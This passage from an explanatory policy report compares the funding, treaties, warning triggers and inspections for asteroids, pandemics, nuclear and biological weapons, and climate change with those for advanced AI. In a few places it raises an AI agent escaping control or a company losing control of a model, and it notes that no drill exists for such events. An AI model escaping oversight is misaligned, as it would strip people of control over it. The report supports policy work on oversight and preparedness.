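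The chance of impact then rose to 3.1% on 18 February and dropped below 1% two days later (NASA, 2025). The rise is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 980,000 kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, sits somewhere on it. If every point is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations might cut the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, even though the astronomers have learned nothing that points to an impact. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

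On 24 February, IAWN (2025) gave the all-clear after the chance of impact fell to 0.004%. Three centres in the US and Europe had calculated the probability. The all-clear came about two months after discovery, less than the 84 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about a single breach.

It was a good test of the warning system, but not of the response to a more serious warning. No treaty obliges any country to launch a deflection mission or pay for one. If a mission might move the likely impact point from one country to another, governments would have to negotiate under great pressure.

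### Pandemics

Pandemic preparation has much more funding and legal backing, but a much worse record. The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it can't force a country to adopt them.

The WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. Many governments did little in February, which an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called a lost month. Governments had agreed in advance that the WHO could declare an emergency, but they hadn't agreed on anything they would have to do when it did.

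Preparedness ratings were a poor guide to how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the US first out of 195 countries and Britain second. Both then had far more deaths per person than South Korea, which ranked ninth, or New Zealand, which ranked 35th. A 2023 study by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, better-rated countries tended to have lower excess mortality, though the US remained a clear exception. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but the adjustments are reasonable, since rich countries have older populations and count deaths more carefully. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws, but could not measure whether leaders would use them in time.

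Rehearsals didn't guarantee success either. In 2016 British officials practised for a flu pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus and found that the country couldn't cope with a severe one. The government had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. An official inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had planned for flu and had concentrated on coping with the disease instead of stopping its spread. An AI exercise could fail in the same way if it covered only the theft of models and the real emergency was an escaped agent.

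Advance research worked much better. CEPI, a partnership of governments and charities founded in 2017 to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, had funded Oxford University's work on a vaccine against MERS, which is caused by a related coronavirus. Oxford's scientists adapted the technique for Covid-19. In 2018, it would have been hard to show that this grant was more than research, so judging it by the question about rehearsal would have undervalued it.

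Since Covid-19, governments have set up the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to help poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and staff. It awarded $338 million in its first round in 2023, about 3% of the $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding that the World Bank and the WHO had estimated was needed.

The WHO's member countries also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Drug companies that join its sharing system would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. Countries left the details of that system to a separate annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It explicitly bars the WHO from ordering lockdowns or vaccine mandates. The US took no part in the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

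### Nuclear weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspectors for nuclear material, and AI has no equivalent. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations by counting and weighing the material, taking samples, and leaving cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved it between visits. If a country diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, the IAEA's rough estimate of the amount needed for one bomb, inspectors aim to detect it within about a month.

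In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force. However, the IAEA says it can no longer draw conclusions about some states with little nuclear material, because they still have an outdated agreement that limits its checks. The regular budget for this work was about €150 million a year in the early 2020s and has grown slowly since.

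The inspectors can detect cheating but can't stop it. In 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The IAEA reported this to the UN Security Council, and years of negotiation followed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. AISI would have a similar problem if it found a danger that a company refused to fix, and it would have no equivalent of the Security Council to report to.

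Inspections also depend on peace. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all its checks inside Iran because of the military conflict there. By June, when its director general addressed the board, it had resumed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and had visited none of Iran's other declared facilities in that reporting period (IAEA 2026). The agreement with Iran was still legally in force, but the IAEA couldn't send inspectors into a war zone.

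The IAEA's main task is to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, so it does little about a war between countries that already have them. Other treaties addressed that danger, but several have ended. The US left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

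A more modest nuclear agreement has lasted. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including in tests, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. By contrast, the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on for AI incidents has no public definition of an incident or deadline for reporting one.

### Biological weapons

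The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that governments can neglect a catastrophic risk for decades after recognising it. The convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but had no permanent staff until 2006. Its secretariat now has about four people. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put the convention's yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Voluntary contributions help a little. The EU has given more than €14 million since 2006, mostly to help developing countries, according to UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention*.

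The convention has no inspectors either. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Countries spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the US rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared they would expose companies' secrets. AI companies today also object that outside evaluators could expose their secrets. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaints procedure to accuse the US and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Only Russia and China voted in the Security Council for an investigation, so none took place.

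CBW Events (2026), which reports on negotiations over the Biological Weapons Convention, acknowledges that the convention lacks institutions and formal verification, but credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. This is plausible, since a clear ban makes it shameful to own such weapons. But they are also hard to control and of limited use in battle, so many armies might have avoided them anyway. In August 2026, negotiators still had much to do to agree on ways to strengthen the convention before a December deadline, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

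### Climate change

Climate change has the most regular reporting and by far the most money. Almost every country belongs to the UN's 1992 climate convention. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government submits a new emissions plan every five years and reports on its progress every two. Experts review the reports, and every five years countries assess their collective progress. Each country sets its own target and faces no fine for missing it. The US left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

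This approach to climate change resembles California's SB 53, which also lets AI companies write their own plans and then requires them to report. But climate reports follow common rules and cover something measurable, since a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country. Two AI companies can disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability.

The UN climate convention's secretariat had a core budget of about €31 million a year in 2022 and 2023, and has about €41 million a year for 2026 and 2027. Total climate finance is about 40,000 times larger. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it doubled from $1.0 trillion in 2020 to just over $2.0 trillion in 2024, and reached about $2.06 trillion in 2025. The total includes new investment and spending that reduces emissions or helps people adapt, from wind farms to a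 household's electric car.

Money from rich countries to poorer ones is a small part of this, at $136.7 billion in 2024, according to Down To Earth. It may fall, because total development aid dropped by 23.3% in 2025, the largest fall on record (NRDC, *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand*, 2026). The US accounted for 70% of the drop.

### The five risks and AI compared

The money columns below give the budget of a main public body for each risk, not total world spending on it. The Biological Weapons Convention has its own row.

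| Risk | Early 2020s budget | Latest budget | Binding treaty or law | Agreed trigger for action | Rehearsed or used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | NASA: $166 million (2022) | $304 million (2026 request) | US law on finding them; no treaty on deflection | 1% chance of impact for a warning, 10% for planning on the ground | Deflection test in 2022, real warning in 2025 |
| Pandemics | WHO, for all its core health work: about $2.5 billion a year (2022–23) | About $2.1 billion a year (2026–27) | International Health Regulations | Report within 24 hours; WHO declares an emergency | Often, with serious failures in 2020 |
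| Nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards: about €150 million | Somewhat more | Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards agreements | Missing or undeclared material; report to the Security Council | Thousands of checks a year |
| Biological weapons | Convention secretariat: about $1.4 million | Probably still only a few million dollars | Biological Weapons Convention | A complaint to the Security Council | Complaint in 2022, no investigation |
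| Climate change | UN secretariat: about €31 million a year (2022–23) | About €41 million a year (2026–27) | UN convention and Paris Agreement | Fixed dates for plans and reports | Reporting cycle in use |
| AI | No public body for testing advanced models | AISI: £66 million (2025/26); CAISI: $10 million (2026) | EU AI Act and some state laws; no treaty on severe risks | Computing thresholds and reporting deadlines in law; companies' own danger levels | Models tested; two US exercises in 2024; no public drill for an escaped agent |

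AI ranks in the middle by these budgets alone. AISI and CAISI together receive nearly $100 million a year, more than the UN's climate secretariat and the biological weapons convention combined. This does not show that the world is better prepared for AI than for climate change, because the budgets fund different kinds of work. AISI runs its own expensive experiments, while the climate secretariat mainly organises meetings and handles reports that governments write at their own expense.

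### Why the spending is hard to compare

Counting all the money instead creates the opposite problem, because most climate finance is commercial. Of the $2.0 trillion in 2024, commercial lenders supplied $572 billion, households $333 billion and companies $327 billion. Governments supplied $140 billion directly. Many of the households wanted a car that was cheaper to run, and would have bought it even if they didn't care about the climate.

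The comparison between climate change and AI depends heavily on whose spending is counted. One comparison that includes everyone's spending divides climate finance of about $2,008 billion by a rough estimate of $542 million for AI safety, including company staff. This gives about $3,700 of climate finance for every dollar spent on AI safety.

The other way is to leave out money that people might have spent for profit or convenience anyway. That leaves the $140 billion from governments for climate change and, for AI, the $300 million for people outside the big companies. The ratio falls to about 470, an eighth of the first answer. Both methods are defensible, since each treats the two risks alike. Someone could also argue for including public development banks and state-owned lenders and companies, which would raise the second ratio to about 2,500.

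The AI figure can vary just as much, depending on what it includes. Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants, reports that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI standards and safety research in fiscal 2026. That is more than five times CAISI's $10 million, but it isn't clear how much of the rest would count as safety work under a strict definition.

None of these ratios shows whether a risk has enough money. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year for climate by 2035, so even $2 trillion is about a third of the minimum. Only $64 billion of that $2 trillion went purely to adapting to a changed climate. There is no comparable estimate for AI. Karnofsky doubted in 2021 that anyone would know how to spend a trillion dollars on it, and that problem still makes an estimate difficult to produce.

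### Why the risks are hard to compare

Deciding how much to spend is much easier when people agree on the odds. Astronomers could calculate the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, publish the number, and correct it as new observations came in. For AI, the specialists Karnofsky cited gave estimates from below 5% to above 95%, and no comparable observations will settle the disagreement.

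Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million for asteroids and comets and one in ten for AI. If he is right, the US government's priorities are hard to defend, because it spends about thirty times more on planetary defence than on CAISI. But his asteroid figure is based on surveys of the sky and the record of past impacts, while his AI figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so a sceptic can reject the AI figure and still accept the asteroid one.

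People who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still agree on what should trigger action, though. The IAEA's inspectors look for missing nuclear material, and their threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks nuclear war is. The EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations works the same way, since a company can check it without predicting a disaster. But a threshold for computing power, unlike one for plutonium, needs regular revision as training methods improve.

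The risks also differ in whether anyone benefits from their source. Nobody profits from an asteroid, which is probably a large part of why governments cooperate so easily on planetary defence. AI is valuable to the companies that build it and to countries that want an advantage over their rivals. In this respect it is more like nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, which governments have found much harder to work together to limit.

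AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons programmes or carbon emissions. Uranium enrichment needs large buildings and specialised machines, and power stations are easy to see. Training a leading model also takes large data centres, which inspectors could visit, but once the model exists, someone can copy it onto hard drives. Inspectors might therefore be able to monitor the training of powerful AI but not its spread.

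### What AI has gained since 2022 and what it lacks

In 2022 there was no public body to test advanced AI models, no binding rules for them in the West, and no legal duty to report an incident. All of these now exist in some places. There is also a UN panel to review the evidence on AI, as there has been for climate change since 1988. The EU has a regulator that can demand documents and take a model off the market, which are stronger powers than the WHO or the biological weapons secretariat has. The older systems took longer to build. The first nuclear bombs were dropped in 1945, but the IAEA did not open until 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970.

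The largest remaining gap is the lack of routine inspections that do not require companies' consent. The European Commission may now examine a model, but AISI and its American counterpart, as well as outside evaluators such as METR, still need that consent. Under a safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors can visit declared nuclear sites without an invitation, and they do so even when nobody suspects a violation. Routine visits matter because an inspection prompted by an accusation begins with a dispute.

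There is also no agreed plan for responding to a warning about AI. When the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1%, the people responsible knew whom to tell and what the next alert level was. Each AI company sets its own danger levels and decides what to do when they are reached. No government has said publicly what it would do in the first day after a company reported losing control of a model. Covid-19 showed that even a well-known alarm can achieve little without an agreed response.

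The third gap is practice by the people who would have to respond. Asteroid specialists hold exercises with emergency officials every few years, although a dangerous impact is very unlikely in their lifetimes. No government is publicly known to have held a comparable drill for an escaped AI agent.

Some of this would cost very little. A duty for countries to warn one another could follow the existing 24-hour rules for disease outbreaks and missile launches, neither of which needs a large new institution. Inspections would cost far more and would require companies and governments to reveal things they prefer to keep secret. Countries have often accepted such rules only after a scare. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the WHO's members widened their reporting duties after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers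 after it emerged in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors.
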